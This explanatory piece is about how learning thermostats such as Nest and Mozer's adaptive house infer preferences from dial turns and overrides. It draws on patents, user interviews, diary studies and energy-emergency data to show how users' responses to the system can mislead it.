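# Preference learning when users change their behaviour in response to the learning system

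## How a system infers preferences from behaviour

Preference learning uses people's behaviour to estimate what they want, so that a machine can act on the estimate. A music service counts skips and replays to pick the next song. A learning thermostat records adjustments to its dial and uses them to build a heating schedule. This is useful because people don't have to enter their preferences themselves. According to Google's guide to its Nest learning thermostat, many owners of ordinary programmable thermostats never program them.

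Some people change their behaviour when they notice that a system is learning from it. Someone who expects a thermostat to learn from every adjustment may put on a jumper on an unusually cold evening rather than touch the dial. Their preferred temperature has not changed, but the thermostat records the same data as it would if they were comfortable. Whether the system still infers the preference correctly depends on what its designers assumed about its users.

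### From a turn of the dial to a preference

To infer preferences from behaviour, a system needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their behaviour. Suppose a woman comes home at six to a room at 17 degrees Celsius and turns the thermostat's dial to 22. The thermostat records only the time and the setting. If its human model is that people set the dial to the temperature they want at that hour, it infers that she wants 22 degrees. If the model is that people who come in cold turn the dial further than they need to, it might infer 20.

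The system then acts on its estimate. The next day it warms the room to 22 before six, and the woman leaves the dial alone when she comes home. Her leaving it alone is the next behaviour in the record, and the system helped cause it.

Machine-learning researchers use the term reward learning for estimating what a person wants from their choices, corrections or ratings, so that a machine can act on it. The estimate takes the form of scores for different outcomes. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from observed behaviour and searches for scores that would make that behaviour sensible. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the scores and searches, by trial and error, for behaviour that earns high ones.

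Economists use a related idea called revealed preference, which is the preference that a person's choices imply. A shopper who chooses pears over apples at the same price reveals a preference for pears. But revealed preferences can differ from true preferences, which *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines as the benefit a person actually gets from each option, which no platform observes.

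### Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away

The Nest Learning Thermostat went on sale in the United States in October 2011. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman's 2013 study of households that had bought one, calls it the country's first mass-market thermostat with machine learning. The thermostat's Auto-Schedule feature took about a week to produce a schedule from the owner's adjustments to the temperature setting, and kept revising it afterwards. Owners could edit the schedule by hand, or switch the feature off and program the device in the usual way.

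Nest did not give its customers the details of the algorithm, but a patent describes one version. *Energy efficiency promoting schedule learning algorithms for intelligent thermostat* (Matsuoka, Astier and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that begins by making the house slightly uncomfortable. A patent covers a range of possible designs, so the thermostats Nest sold may not have followed every step. In the heating season, the thermostat holds a constant 62 degrees Fahrenheit (about 17 Celsius), which is low enough that most occupants will want to change it. Each change expires, after two hours in the main example, and the setpoint (the temperature the controller is told to reach) returns to 62. Anyone who is still at home and still cold has to turn the dial again.

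To the inventors' surprise, bothering people in this way produced a better schedule than quietly recording what they do. However, an expiry time under 30 minutes annoys the occupants too much, and one over six hours makes it hard to pick out the periods when the house is empty or everyone is asleep.

One example in the patent follows an occupant through a single day. The occupant sets the temperature to 72 degrees at 7:15 a.m. and goes out before the setting lapses at 9:15. At 5:20 p.m. the occupant sets 68, which lapses at 7:20, and at 7:45 sets 69, which lapses at 9:45. The next day's schedule is 72 degrees from 7:15 to 9:15 a.m., 62 until 5:20 p.m., and 69 until 9:45. The algorithm has closed the 25-minute gap between the evening settings and kept the later of the two temperatures.

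Other rules decide which adjustments count. If someone sets the temperature to 77 and changes it to 72 half an hour later, the system ignores the 77 as a mistake. It also ignores a setting that someone cancels after 20 minutes, but it adds one that lasts 45 minutes or more to the schedule for an hour. Once a schedule is running, the system changes it, or suggests a change, when someone makes similar adjustments three days in a row (within 5 degrees and 60 minutes of each other).

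Together, these rules amount to a human model, although none of them mentions preferences or probabilities: people who are at home and uncomfortable turn the dial, a quick reversal is an error, and anything that happens three days in a row is routine. The model is reasonable, but it can easily be wrong. A guest who likes a cool house and stays from Monday to Wednesday satisfies the three-day rule just as a habit would.

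The first Nest thermostat had a feature called Auto-Away, which used a motion sensor in the wall unit. When the sensor detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat switched to an energy-saving temperature that the owner had chosen. The human model here is that people who are at home pass the thermostat every so often. When someone spends the afternoon working in a back room and doesn't pass it, the thermostat turns the heating down even though they are home.

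Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes a redesign of Auto-Schedule that treats every interaction as a message about the preferred temperature, and a lack of interaction as a sign of satisfaction. The fourth-generation thermostat has a successor called Smart Schedule. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, owners can let it change the schedule automatically, have it propose changes for approval, or turn it off, and they can erase the temperatures it has learned. Google's *An introduction to learning* says that an older model with Auto-Schedule off will not add a new temperature to the schedule, even if the owner selects it repeatedly.

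### How much one choice proves

Under the patent's rules a turn of the dial either counts or does not. Reward learning often uses a graded human model in which people usually choose what they like best, sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. In this noisy-choice model the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(beta times its value). Written out in full:

P(c | θ) = exp(β · V(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β · V(c′, θ))

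Here θ is the person's preference, V(c, θ) is the value of option c to someone with that preference, and the sum runs over every option c′ on offer. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the best option almost every time.

Suppose a person's ideal temperature is either 20 or 22 degrees Celsius, each equally likely beforehand, and their dial offers only those two settings. The value of a setting is minus its distance in degrees from the ideal, and β is 1. If the ideal is 22, then choosing 22 has value 0 and choosing 20 has value −2, so the probability of choosing 22 is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the ideal is 20, the values swap and the probability of choosing 22 is about 0.12. After observing one choice of 22, the system updates its belief using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising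 a belief on new evidence. The probability that the ideal is 22 becomes 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12), or 88%.

Each further choice of 22 multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.12, about 7.4. Three such choices multiply the odds by about 403 and raise the belief to 99.8%.

That multiplication is valid only if the three choices are independent given the person's ideal temperature. They may not be if settings expire. A person who chooses 22 for the evening and restores it twice when it lapses has turned the dial three times but has arguably made only one decision. If the later turns merely repeat the first, they add no evidence, and the belief should stay at 88%.

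The figure of 0.12 is based on the assumption that people whose ideal is 20 choose 22 only by mistake, and that how the thermostat will use the choice doesn't affect how often they do so. Suppose instead that these people have found that the schedule drifts downwards after they set it, and choose 22 half the time to compensate. The multiplier for each choice then falls from 7.4 to 0.88/0.5, or about 1.8. One choice of 22 now supports 64% confidence that the person's ideal is 22, and three support 85%. A system that still uses 0.12 will be 99.8% confident after three choices, and will become more confident with each further choice of 22.

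### The exogeneity assumption

The exogeneity assumption is the assumption that a person's behaviour depends on their preferences and the situation, and not on the algorithm observing them. In symbols, for a behaviour b, a preference θ, a situation s and any algorithm A:

P(b | θ, s, A) = P(b | θ, s)

Cen and colleagues point out that if users don't change their behaviour in response to a recommendation system, a user who sees a given video will "like" it with the same probability whichever algorithm recommended it.

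The assumption still holds when the system changes the user's situation. A thermostat that lets the room cool to 62 degrees Fahrenheit will collect more dial turns than one that does not, but people would turn the dial in a room that cold no matter what had cooled it. The assumption fails when someone in the same cold room, at the same hour and with the same preference, turns the dial differently because of what they expect the thermostat to learn.

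Cen and colleagues formalise the difference between naive and strategic behaviour with a model of repeated interactions. At each step t, the platform offers an item Z, the user responds with behaviour B, and the user gets a payoff U that depends on both. A naive user maximises the payoff of the current step, while a strategic user maximises the expected total over all T steps. Because today's response affects later recommendations, the strategic user's best response depends on the algorithm and on how long they expect to deal with it. When T is 1, there are no later recommendations to influence, so both users behave the same way. Strategic users act on what they believe about the algorithm, so a mistaken belief can change their behaviour just as an accurate one can.

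Strategic behaviour may be easier with some systems than with others, depending on whether the user's signal also changes what they experience. In the model, pressing "like" or "dislike" need not affect how much a listener enjoys the song, so the listener can use the button just to influence the algorithm. Turning up a thermostat heats the room, so anyone who does it to mislead the system has to sit in the heat, at least for a while.

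The assumption fails in practice. Cen and colleagues ran an experiment with a custom music player in which participants who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those two buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it relied mainly on listening time.

To compare its old and new algorithms in simulation, Nest Labs used records of dial turns from owners who had disabled Auto-Schedule in the first weeks after installation. It chose these owners because, it said, their turns reflected "actual user preference rather than responses to the learned schedule". This implies that other owners' turns are partly responses to the algorithm. However, people who switch off the learning so early may well differ from those who keep it.

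Nest Labs also reports that in early trials, when the thermostat started with a preset schedule, people over-adjusted it and ended up with a schedule that wasted more energy than if the device had started blank. Part of this may be ordinary discomfort at temperatures nobody had asked for, which is consistent with exogeneity. The company says people were resisting a schedule they had not chosen. If so, how far they turned the dial reflected their objection to the schedule as well as the temperatures they preferred.

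### Coadaptation

Coadaptation is the process in which people and a system each change in response to the other. Biologists had long used the word for living things that adapt to one another. Wendy Mackay applied it to people and technology in her doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which studied software that users could configure. *Users and Customizable Software* (Mackay, 1990) defined co-adaptive phenomena as those in which the environment affects human behaviour while human behaviour affects the environment. She thought existing research covered only half of this. One school treated technology as a fixed cause that acts on an organisation, and the other treated the organisation as the cause and technology as something its managers choose.

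Her evidence came from a two-year study of the Information Lens, a program that let people write rules for sorting their email, and from interviews and configuration files of 51 staff members at Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project. She later recalled in *From Gaia to HCI* that new software versions overwhelmed some users, who changed their working habits to suit the software, while others painstakingly rebuilt the new version until it worked like the old one. She chose the term "co-adaptation" to distinguish this process from biological co-evolution, which involves changes in DNA and takes far longer. She got the biological idea from James Lovelock's book *Gaia*, in which he argues that living things regulate their atmosphere.

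Mackay's users changed their software on purpose. Someone who writes a rule to file all messages from the payroll office has given an instruction, so the software has nothing to infer. People change a learning thermostat as a side effect of trying to get warm, so the thermostat adapts to them using a model of its users that may be wrong. Yang and Newman also used the term "coadaptation" for Nest owners, who adjusted their behaviour based on their understanding of how the device worked, even when that understanding was partial.

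The Nest thermostat is also designed to influence the choices from which it learns a temperature schedule. It displays a leaf when someone chooses an energy-efficient temperature, and Google says the leaf becomes harder to earn over time, to encourage further saving.

### Six responses to a learning system

People who notice that a system is learning from them can respond in several ways, and these responses distort the record of their behaviour differently or not at all.

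| Response | What the person is doing | Example with a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Replacing what the system did with what they want | The schedule lowers the heating at nine, and someone who is still up turns it back to 21 |
| Teaching | Behaving strategically to help the system infer their preferences correctly | An owner enters only the changes that ought to recur, and sits through one chilly evening so as not to record an exception |
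| Gaming | Behaving strategically to make the system infer something false that benefits them | A tenant who wants 21 sets 24, because the thermostat will average it with a housemate's 18 |
| Resisting | Stopping the system from learning or from taking control | An owner switches Auto-Schedule off and holds one temperature all day |
| Withdrawing | Ceasing to give the system any input | An owner who has lost interest no longer touches the dial, comfortable or not |
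| Accommodating | Changing habits to suit what the system expects or does well | Someone working in a back room walks past the motion sensor every hour to keep the heating on |

Yang and Newman's interviews and diaries contain cases of correcting, teaching, resisting and accommodating, but none of gaming. Withdrawing appears only in a weak form, with most participants paying less attention to the schedule once they had settled down with it.

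These categories are harder to separate in practice than in a table. An override, a manual change that replaces a setting the system chose or scheduled, is often naive, made because the person is cold and wants to be warm. The same override can be teaching if the person makes it partly so that tomorrow's schedule will be right. Teaching and gaming can also involve the same turn of the dial and differ only in whether the person wants the system to infer their preferences correctly, which the system can't tell from the turn itself. Owners who have withdrawn and owners who are content both leave the dial alone, so the rule that silence means satisfaction counts both as content. Some of these ambiguities would remain however many turns the system recorded.

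The table covers changes in how people act on their preferences, so it omits changes in the preferences themselves. Someone who spends a winter at 19 degrees and comes to like it will stop turning the dial up, but so will someone who still wants 21 and has given up asking for it. A system that infers that both prefer 19 will be right about the first person and wrong about the second.

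## What Nest owners did when the thermostat misread them

In August 2012, a software designer in California reported that his family had turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, was staying with them. Their Nest thermostat recorded the change correctly but treated the lower setting as one the family would want every day, although they had chosen it for her.

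A system misreads a person when it records their action correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about why they took it. A random error is a slip by the person, such as turning the dial to 22 when they meant 20, and slips tend to cancel out as the record grows. In the noisy-choice example, someone whose ideal is 20 degrees chooses 22 by mistake 12% of the time, so they will do it three times running only about once in 590 attempts. But a guest who likes 22 and stays for three nights will normally produce the same three choices, and each further night makes the system more confident of the wrong answer.

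A system can misread people even when they aren't behaving strategically. The Californian family were thinking about the daughter, and would presumably have turned an ordinary thermostat down just as far. The exogeneity assumption therefore holds here, but the human model failed because it made no allowance for guests. Owners who discover a misreading may start to use the dial differently because of it, and the exogeneity assumption may then fail too.

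### The interviews and diaries

The Californian was one of 23 people from 19 households whom Yang and Newman interviewed between February and September 2012, nearly all by phone. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when they came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and what they thought of it. Once a week they sent in screenshots of the schedule and of the hours the heating or cooling had run. The researchers compared the screenshots with the diaries to find out why the settings had changed, which the thermostat's own record could not have shown.

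In each household, the researchers identified the person mainly in charge of the thermostat, usually the one who had bought and installed it. Eighteen of these 19 people were men. In four households, the researchers also interviewed a second user. Many participants worked in software or design, and most were fairly affluent. The Nest cost $249 when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. The researchers found some participants through their online posts about the Nest.

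A sample like this can show which kinds of response occur, but not how common they are. It probably overstates how hard people work to understand a thermostat, because most of these owners were keen on technology and eight of the ten diary households had owned their Nest for less than three weeks. When the researchers returned to some of the households a year later, the early interest had faded.

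### Changes that lasted too long or not long enough

The Californian, P16 in the study, said in February that his Nest seemed to understand what temperature he liked, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. He complained, "I can't train it to make different assumptions". He said it went only by the time of day, and his family did not keep to a fixed schedule.

Turning the temperature down for his daughter was naive behaviour. His complaint about training suggests that he had since tried teaching the thermostat and given up. Uninstalling it would have counted as resisting, but he had not yet done so.

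P16's account of how the Nest learned may have been too simple. He spoke as if turning the temperature down once was enough to change the schedule, but under the three-day rule in Nest's patent it would not have been. If the daughter stayed for three hot days, the schedule would have been the same under either account, and P16 could have found out which was right only by experimenting in his own house.

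P13, an interaction designer in Michigan, had the opposite complaint. P13 would correct the thermostat in the evening by setting it to 75 degrees Fahrenheit (24 Celsius) and expect it to stay there for the night, but the Nest changed it. P13 called the device "arrogant" and wanted a setting to make it less so.

P16's thermostat kept a change that he meant to be temporary, and P13's dropped one that was meant to last the night. Making the device more or less likely to keep manual changes would have helped one of them and hurt the other, because a turn of the dial doesn't indicate how long the person wants the setting to last. P13's theory that the Nest did whatever it thought was right may also have overestimated the device, since many ordinary programmable thermostats that learn nothing also drop a manual change when the next scheduled setting begins.

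### Walking past the sensor

P4, a software developer who lived alone in Arizona, was working at home one afternoon when he noticed the house getting warm. It had reached about 80 degrees Fahrenheit (27 Celsius) because the thermostat's Auto-Away feature had wrongly registered the house as empty. He set the temperature back to 73 and switched Auto-Away off. He wasn't sure that would be enough, so for the next six hours he walked past the thermostat once an hour so that it would detect him.

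In one afternoon he had corrected the thermostat, resisted it and accommodated it. If the house stayed cool, he could not tell whether that was because Auto-Away was off or because the sensor kept detecting him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out, and he regretted disabling the feature. He still left it off because he suspected it would make the same mistake again, though he could not test this while it was off.

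If Auto-Away had still been running, the walks would have let it detect correctly that he was at home. But they would also have hidden the fault, because the record would have shown hourly detections with no sign that he was getting up from his desk to cause them.

A person can be wrong about how a system works and still find a habit that gets results. *Genie* (2016), a study of office thermostats, quotes a weekend worker who thought the building's managers shut down temperature control centrally on Saturdays and Sundays, and who kept turning it back on. In fact the system switched itself off after two hours, whether or not anyone was moving about. Turning it back on was the right response in either case, so the worker had no reason to give up the mistaken belief.

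In the first couple of weeks, P14, an optometrist in Texas, found that Auto-Away came on when his household didn't want it to. Someone would press the thermostat to show that they were still at home. Later it hardly came on at all, even when he wanted it to, and he suspected that they had trained it to stop by pressing it too often. Months afterwards he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement.

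His first theory matches a mechanism that Nest's engineers had described. *Control unit with automatic setback capability* (Matsuoka, Astier and colleagues, 2012) sets out a version of Auto-Away in which the thermostat can adjust its waiting time when someone changes the setting by hand after it has wrongly registered the house as empty. If P14's device worked this way, each press corrected the temperature and supplied evidence that the device should wait longer next time. The household was only correcting a mistake, and its presses gave the thermostat accurate information.

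The second theory, that the sensor was badly placed, explains the early trouble better than the later trouble. Such a sensor misses people, so Auto-Away should come on too often, as it did at first, but this alone doesn't explain why it later stopped. The thermostat may have tested its own sensor. *Smart-home device that self-qualifies for away-state functionality* (Fisher and Matsuoka, 2016) describes a device that takes readings during a trial period to determine whether it is fit to use an away feature. A thermostat that failed such a test might stop using Auto-Away altogether. Nothing in P14's account shows that his thermostat ran one, and he had no way to check.

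### Starting again with fewer adjustments

P17, a software designer in Minnesota, adjusted his Nest constantly in the first week because it was fun. He then looked at the schedule it had built and found it "all over the map". The thermostat had no way to record that he was playing, so it treated those adjustments as evidence of what he wanted. He concluded that the thermostat memorised whatever he did, so he erased the schedule and started again, making no more than three adjustments a day.

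This is the clearest example of teaching in the study. P17 held back adjustments he might otherwise have made so that the ones he did make would produce a sensible schedule. His theory was incomplete but roughly right, because the method in Nest's patent copies what people do, apart from a few tidying rules.

After nine months, P17 reported that his Nest had stopped learning. He said it had worked until he deleted the temporary changes it had stored, so the failure was probably his fault. But the thermostat may have become less responsive with age, regardless of what he deleted. Nest Labs later gave the example of an owner who installed the thermostat in mid-December and at first liked 72 degrees at nine in the morning, but a few weeks later repeatedly turned it down to 69. The company said that its original algorithm would have missed this change. P17 could not separate the two explanations,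 because the thermostat was also older by the time he made the deletions.

Other owners kept their habits and edited the schedules their thermostats had learned. P9's schedule had more temperature changes than he thought he needed, and P8 deleted a number of small ones. P2 found a schedule on his thermostat three days after installing it, and rewrote the schedule three days later. He wrote in his diary that the instructions called for trust, "perhaps before trust is earned".

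These schedule edits are corrections, and the system can learn more from them than from a turn of the dial. Someone who turns the dial down at nine in the evening may want a cooler room for an hour or for the rest of the winter, but deleting the nine o'clock setting from the schedule clearly shows that they don't want it to recur.

### The owners who were content

Nine of the 23 participants said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight thought the learning worked badly. Yang and Newman describe the nine as more than half, which is true of the 17 people whose opinion of the learning they list but not of all the participants.

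Many of the contented owners kept regular hours or liked about the same temperature all the time. What they did one day was a good guide to what they would want the next, so the Nest's human model was roughly correct. Owners who changed the temperature as their circumstances changed had more trouble. The same algorithm could be accurate in one house and wrong in another, even if both owners were equally clear about what they wanted.

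Owners could be content with the Nest even when it had inferred the wrong thing. P14 was among the nine contented owners, despite his months of trouble with Auto-Away. So was P7, who said that everything about the Nest was straightforward except the learning, and wondered whether hourly changes would confuse it. These owners were willing to fix the schedule by hand when it went wrong, and they were satisfied partly because the phone app made that easy.

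Yang and Newman concede that the first Nest could have used more information, such as who was at home, whether there were guests and how hot it was outside. They argue that more sensors would still not solve the problem, because some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern, and they propose letting owners mark a change as an exception. P16's case partly supports them. A sensor that counted people could have detected an extra person in the house, and a cautious algorithm could have ignored every change made during the visit. But it would then also have ignored any change the family made for themselves that week and wanted to keep.

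### Other reasons for changing the temperature

Researchers can't tell from nineteen households of enthusiasts how often people adjust their homes for reasons a thermostat would miss. They need to ask people at the time. For *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) sent short surveys to the phones of adults in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado in the autumn of 2023. They sent some just after someone had adjusted the thermostat and others at random times, and each time asked what the person had changed in the past hour and why.

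Of 528 completed surveys, 220 gave one or more motives, which the researchers sorted into categories without looking at the rest of each survey. In 118 of these, the person was reacting to being too hot or too cold, and 47% of the responses included a non-thermal motive. Thirty-six mentioned conditions outdoors, 19 mentioned another person (for example, "Wife"), 18 mentioned a routine and only one mentioned money.

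The 47% covers changes to clothes, windows, blinds, fans, portable heaters and physical activity as well as to the thermostat, so it is not the share of thermostat changes that a learning system would misread. Someone who closes the blinds at dusk for privacy, for example, has given the thermostat no input. Surveys that followed a thermostat change contained far fewer actions with miscellaneous motives than the random surveys did, so the proportion for thermostats alone is probably lower. The sample was also small and self-selected, and the weather was mild for much of the period. Even so, the 19 social answers show that P16's situation was not an isolated case. In each of them, somebody changed something for another person's sake, and a system that treated the change as that somebody's own preference would have been wrong.

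Sensor data are consistent with this. *CityLearn v2* (2024), which describes software for simulating how buildings use energy, cites a case study of 20 occupants. For seven of them, turning up the heating did not correlate with any environmental measurement, including indoor and outdoor temperature. These people may have had other reasons for turning it up, or there may have been too little data to reveal a pattern.

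People can also adjust the thermostat for comfort but misunderstand how the heating works. *Thermostat wars* (2019), a report by the Canadian electricity company BC Hydro, lists as a common misconception the idea that a higher setting warms a house faster. Electric baseboard heaters deliver heat at the same rate whatever the setting. If someone wants 20 degrees quickly and chooses 25, the thermostat records a temperature they don't want.

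People may accept discomfort on purpose, too. P12 in the Nest study noticed his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. He said he didn't mind being less comfortable because it was a conscious decision. If the thermostat had inferred that he now liked a warmer house, it would have been wrong about his comfort, but it would have chosen the right setting for as long as he cared about the running time.

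### The Michigan gas emergency

Occasionally an outside event gives thousands of households the same reason to change their thermostat settings at once. On the morning of 30 January 2019, in extreme cold, a fire broke out at the largest gas storage site of Consumers Energy, a utility that serves about half of Michigan's households. At 2:30 p.m. the company asked customers to use less gas. At 10:30 p.m. the state sent a mobile phone alert asking people to turn their heating down to 65 degrees Fahrenheit (18 Celsius) or less through Friday.

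Brewer and Crozier (2025) measured the response in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, using data that owners of Ecobee smart thermostats had agreed to share. They compared 3,036 households in Michigan with 9,221 in four neighbouring states, where it was just as cold but households had received no request. Subtracting the change in the neighbouring states from the change in Michigan removes the effect of the weather, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, as they did during a cold spell ten days earlier.

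The request lowered settings by 1.1 degrees Fahrenheit on average. Almost all of the compliance came after the phone alert, beginning within five minutes. The share of households at or below 65 degrees had risen only 0.4 percentage points more than expected in the eight hours before the alert, but averaged 14 points above the expected level afterwards. Households that usually kept their heating between 63 and 65 degrees, and so had to do little or nothing to comply, still turned it down by about a degree.

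These people are unlikely to have suddenly come to prefer a cooler house. They were responding to an emergency, not to a learning algorithm, so exogeneity holds here as it did for P16. But a thermostat with no information about the fire would have recorded only the lower settings. Anyone who followed the alert exactly, turning the heating down on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday evenings, would have satisfied the three-day rule in Nest's patent.

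Some of the reduction also continued after the emergency, which ended at midnight on Thursday. Brewer and Crozier suggest some people had not yet got round to changing their thermostats back. A system that treated an untouched dial as a sign of satisfaction would have counted the emergency setting as a preference.

The data are also ambiguous about why many owners put their thermostats on hold, which keeps one temperature and suspends the schedule. During the emergency, the share on hold rose from 27% to 40% in Michigan and from 28% to 38% in the neighbouring states. Most of the Michigan owners who pressed hold would therefore probably have done so anyway because of the cold, and the record of a single house doesn't show whether its owner was responding to the governor's request. Brewer and Crozier did not examine what any thermostat learned from the episode, so any effect on a learned schedule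 is an inference.

### Several people and one dial

Unlike in these cases, in a shared home it can be unclear who would have to explain the change. P10, a professor in Colorado with a family of four, entered his schedule by hand because he did not want the Nest to learn from his relatives. He thought they set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to change it when they went out.

P10 resisted the thermostat's learning because he thought it would otherwise make a bad inference. His relatives may have seen this differently, since their turns of the dial presumably reflected what they wanted, and his schedule kept the thermostat from learning from them. Yang and Newman interviewed nobody else in the household.

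Sintov, White and Walpole (2019), in *Thermostat wars?*, studied how households in central Ohio settled such differences. Every night for two weeks, one person in each of 112 homes answered two questions, about changes to the thermostat and about any discussion of the temperature. The researchers classed a discussion as an agreement if people agreed throughout, a compromise if they disagreed at first but agreed by the end, and a conflict if they disagreed throughout.

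People adjusted the thermostat more often on days with an agreement or a compromise, and less often on days with a conflict. The researchers had expected the reverse. Their model, which controls for whether anyone in the house felt too hot or too cold, implies that an agreement multiplied the odds of an adjustment by about 2.6, a compromise by about 2.3, and a conflict by about a quarter. The conflict estimate is based on only 31 days, and the diaries don't show whether the argument prevented the adjustment. If the pattern is real, a thermostat will tend to receive little input on the days when people disagree most about the temperature.

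Women in the study preferred warmer rooms than men did and reported more uncomfortable days, an average of 0.77 over the fortnight compared with 0.21 for men. Men were more likely to report agreements and compromises. One possible explanation is that men got their way more often. Another, which Sintov gives in Ohio State University's *How household occupants describe temperature discussions differs among men and women*, is that a woman may see a conflict where a man sees a compromise. Only one person in each home kept a diary, so the study can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The households were also richer and better educated than most.

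Sintov says in CNN's *Who's winning the thermostat wars in your home?* (2019) that in some homes one person takes ownership of the thermostat and the others get no say. Suppose that person wants 18 degrees and another wants 22, and the thermostat averages all the settings it receives. It will settle on 20 if they make equal numbers of adjustments, but on 18.4 if the first person makes nine out of ten. The estimate moves towards the person who uses the dial more, even though neither person's preference has changed, and regardless of how strongly the other person feels.

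The rule about quick reversals in Nest's patent can favour whoever touches the dial last. Discarding a 77 that is changed to 72 half an hour later makes sense if one person made both changes, but if two people did, the thermostat records only the second person's preference. *Genie* found two people in a shared office who wanted different temperatures and changed the setting several times a day. In a thermostat's record, this would look like one person repeatedly changing their mind.

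In the BC Hydro survey, nearly 60% of people who argued with their partners about the thermostat admitted to changing it when the partner wasn't looking, and more than half had waited for the partner to leave home. About one in five had changed it purely to annoy the partner. A setting chosen for that reason may not be a temperature that anybody wants. But it isn't gaming, because the change is aimed at the partner, and the person may not have considered what the thermostat will infer.

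The design of the controls also affects whose preferences the thermostat records. P22, who lived with P14 in Texas, had found their previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than touch it. Once they had the Nest, she changed the temperature from her phone. The household's record could therefore look quite different even if her preferences had not changed.

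Even owners who want to know who did what may not be able to find out. Google's Home/Away Assist uses people's phones to help determine whether anyone is at home. According to Google's *Learn more about Home/Away Assist*, the activity history shows users when their own phone left or came back, but for anyone else it shows only that "a phone came home". This protects people's privacy from others in the house but makes a wrong inference harder to trace to its cause.

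A shared setting may not be anyone's ideal, even when nobody is fighting over it. If one person wants 18 degrees, another wants 22, and they agree on 20, the thermostat learns their compromise. When one of them goes away for a week, the schedule will be two degrees wrong for whoever stays at home.

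## What overrides and silence reveal

Someone at home whose thermostat schedule is two degrees too cold may override it or put up with it. A learning system has to interpret either the override or the silence.

### Overrides depend on what the system did first

An override is a response to the system's last action. A woman who likes 21 degrees will turn the dial up if the thermostat keeps her house at 18, turn it down if the thermostat keeps it at 24, and leave it alone at 21. This is consistent with the exogeneity assumption, but a system that records only the settings people chose, and not what it was doing when they chose them, can easily infer the wrong preferences.

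Suppose a man wants 20 degrees on evenings when he is busy around the house and 22 when he sits and reads, and he splits his evenings equally between the two. His thermostat is set to 20. He leaves it alone on the busy evenings and turns it up to 22 on the others, so every override is a 22. A system that averaged his overrides would heat the house to 22 every evening. To do better, it would have to count his silence on the busy evenings as evidence for 20.

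The timing of overrides also suggests that people are responding to a recent change. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used records from Ecobee thermostats to model how long people take to override a new setting. On average, an override of 2 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1 Celsius) comes after about 30 minutes, and one of 8 degrees after about 15. Kang, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal monitoring of twenty homes reveals spatiotemporal dynamics*, found a similar pattern during the cooling season in Massachusetts and Colorado. They suggest that people act once their accumulated discomfort reaches a threshold. Their analysis excludes changes made more than 150 minutes after the event they measured from, so it covers only fairly quick responses.

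In the simplest version of this idea, people act once the discomfort in degrees multiplied by the time in minutes reaches a fixed total. Kane and Sharma's averages don't quite fit, because 2 degrees for 30 minutes gives 60 degree-minutes and 8 degrees for 15 minutes gives 120. Part of the gap may arise because a house takes time to cool or warm, so nobody feels the full 8 degrees immediately. If discomfort does accumulate, a system can treat a setting as accepted too soon. A system that checked after 20 minutes would often record success for a 2-degree change that somebody was about to reverse.

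Some overrides are easy to learn from. In three of the homes that Kang and colleagues monitored, one person regularly changed the setting at 9 or 10 p.m., perhaps because the schedule didn't match their bedtime. But the temperature people choose can mislead, because it controls the temperature at the thermostat and they may be in another room. The largest difference between the thermostat and an occupied room averaged 4 degrees Fahrenheit across the 20 homes. If the thermostat is in the hall and the bedroom is 4 degrees colder, someone who wants the bedroom at 70 has to set 74.

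### The adaptive house

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, used his own home to test a system that learned from overrides. The system, ACHE (Adaptive Control of Home Environments), ran the heating, lighting, ventilation and hot water, and treated a manual adjustment as a sign that it had failed to anticipate the inhabitant's needs. Mozer also ended up changing his own schedule.

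ACHE put discomfort and energy on a single scale of cost. Mozer's slides, *adaptive house*, give the quantity that it tried to minimise:

J(t₀) = E[ lim (κ→∞) (1/κ) Σ ( d(xₜ) + e(uₜ) ) ]

The sum runs over the κ time intervals after the present one, t₀. In interval t, xₜ is the state of the house and uₜ is the system's decision. The cost of discomfort is d, and the cost of energy is e. J is ACHE's expected average cost per interval over the long run.

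For the lights, ACHE calculated cost as the price of the electricity plus a one-cent penalty for each device that the inhabitant adjusted by hand. It usually chose the setting with the lowest expected cost, but 5% of the time it tried the next lower-energy setting instead. If nobody turned the light back up, ACHE had saved energy without causing discomfort, and it kept the new setting. If somebody did, the one-cent penalty applied.

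Without the trials, a system that started too bright and waited for complaints might waste electricity indefinitely, because people seldom get up to dim a lamp that is only a little brighter than they need. The trials make up only 5% of decisions, or one in 20 on average, so four successful steps down would take about 80 decisions, and the inhabitant might not notice the room getting darker.

How often an inhabitant has to object before ACHE stops dimming a lamp depends on the one-cent charge for each objection. Suppose that dimming the lamp saves 50 watts for two hours, which is worth one cent at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the inhabitant objects immediately, ACHE saves nothing and is charged one cent. If p is the probability of an objection, the expected gain from dimming is (1 − p) − p cents, which is positive when p is below one half. Someone who objects on two evenings in five will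 therefore keep coming home to a dim lamp. If the price of electricity doubles, the expected gain becomes 2(1 − p) − p cents, and dimming remains worthwhile until the person objects two times in three, even though their preference for bright light hasn't changed.

An inhabitant who sits in the gloom and puts up with it costs ACHE nothing under this rule.

### Controllers that win when nobody objects

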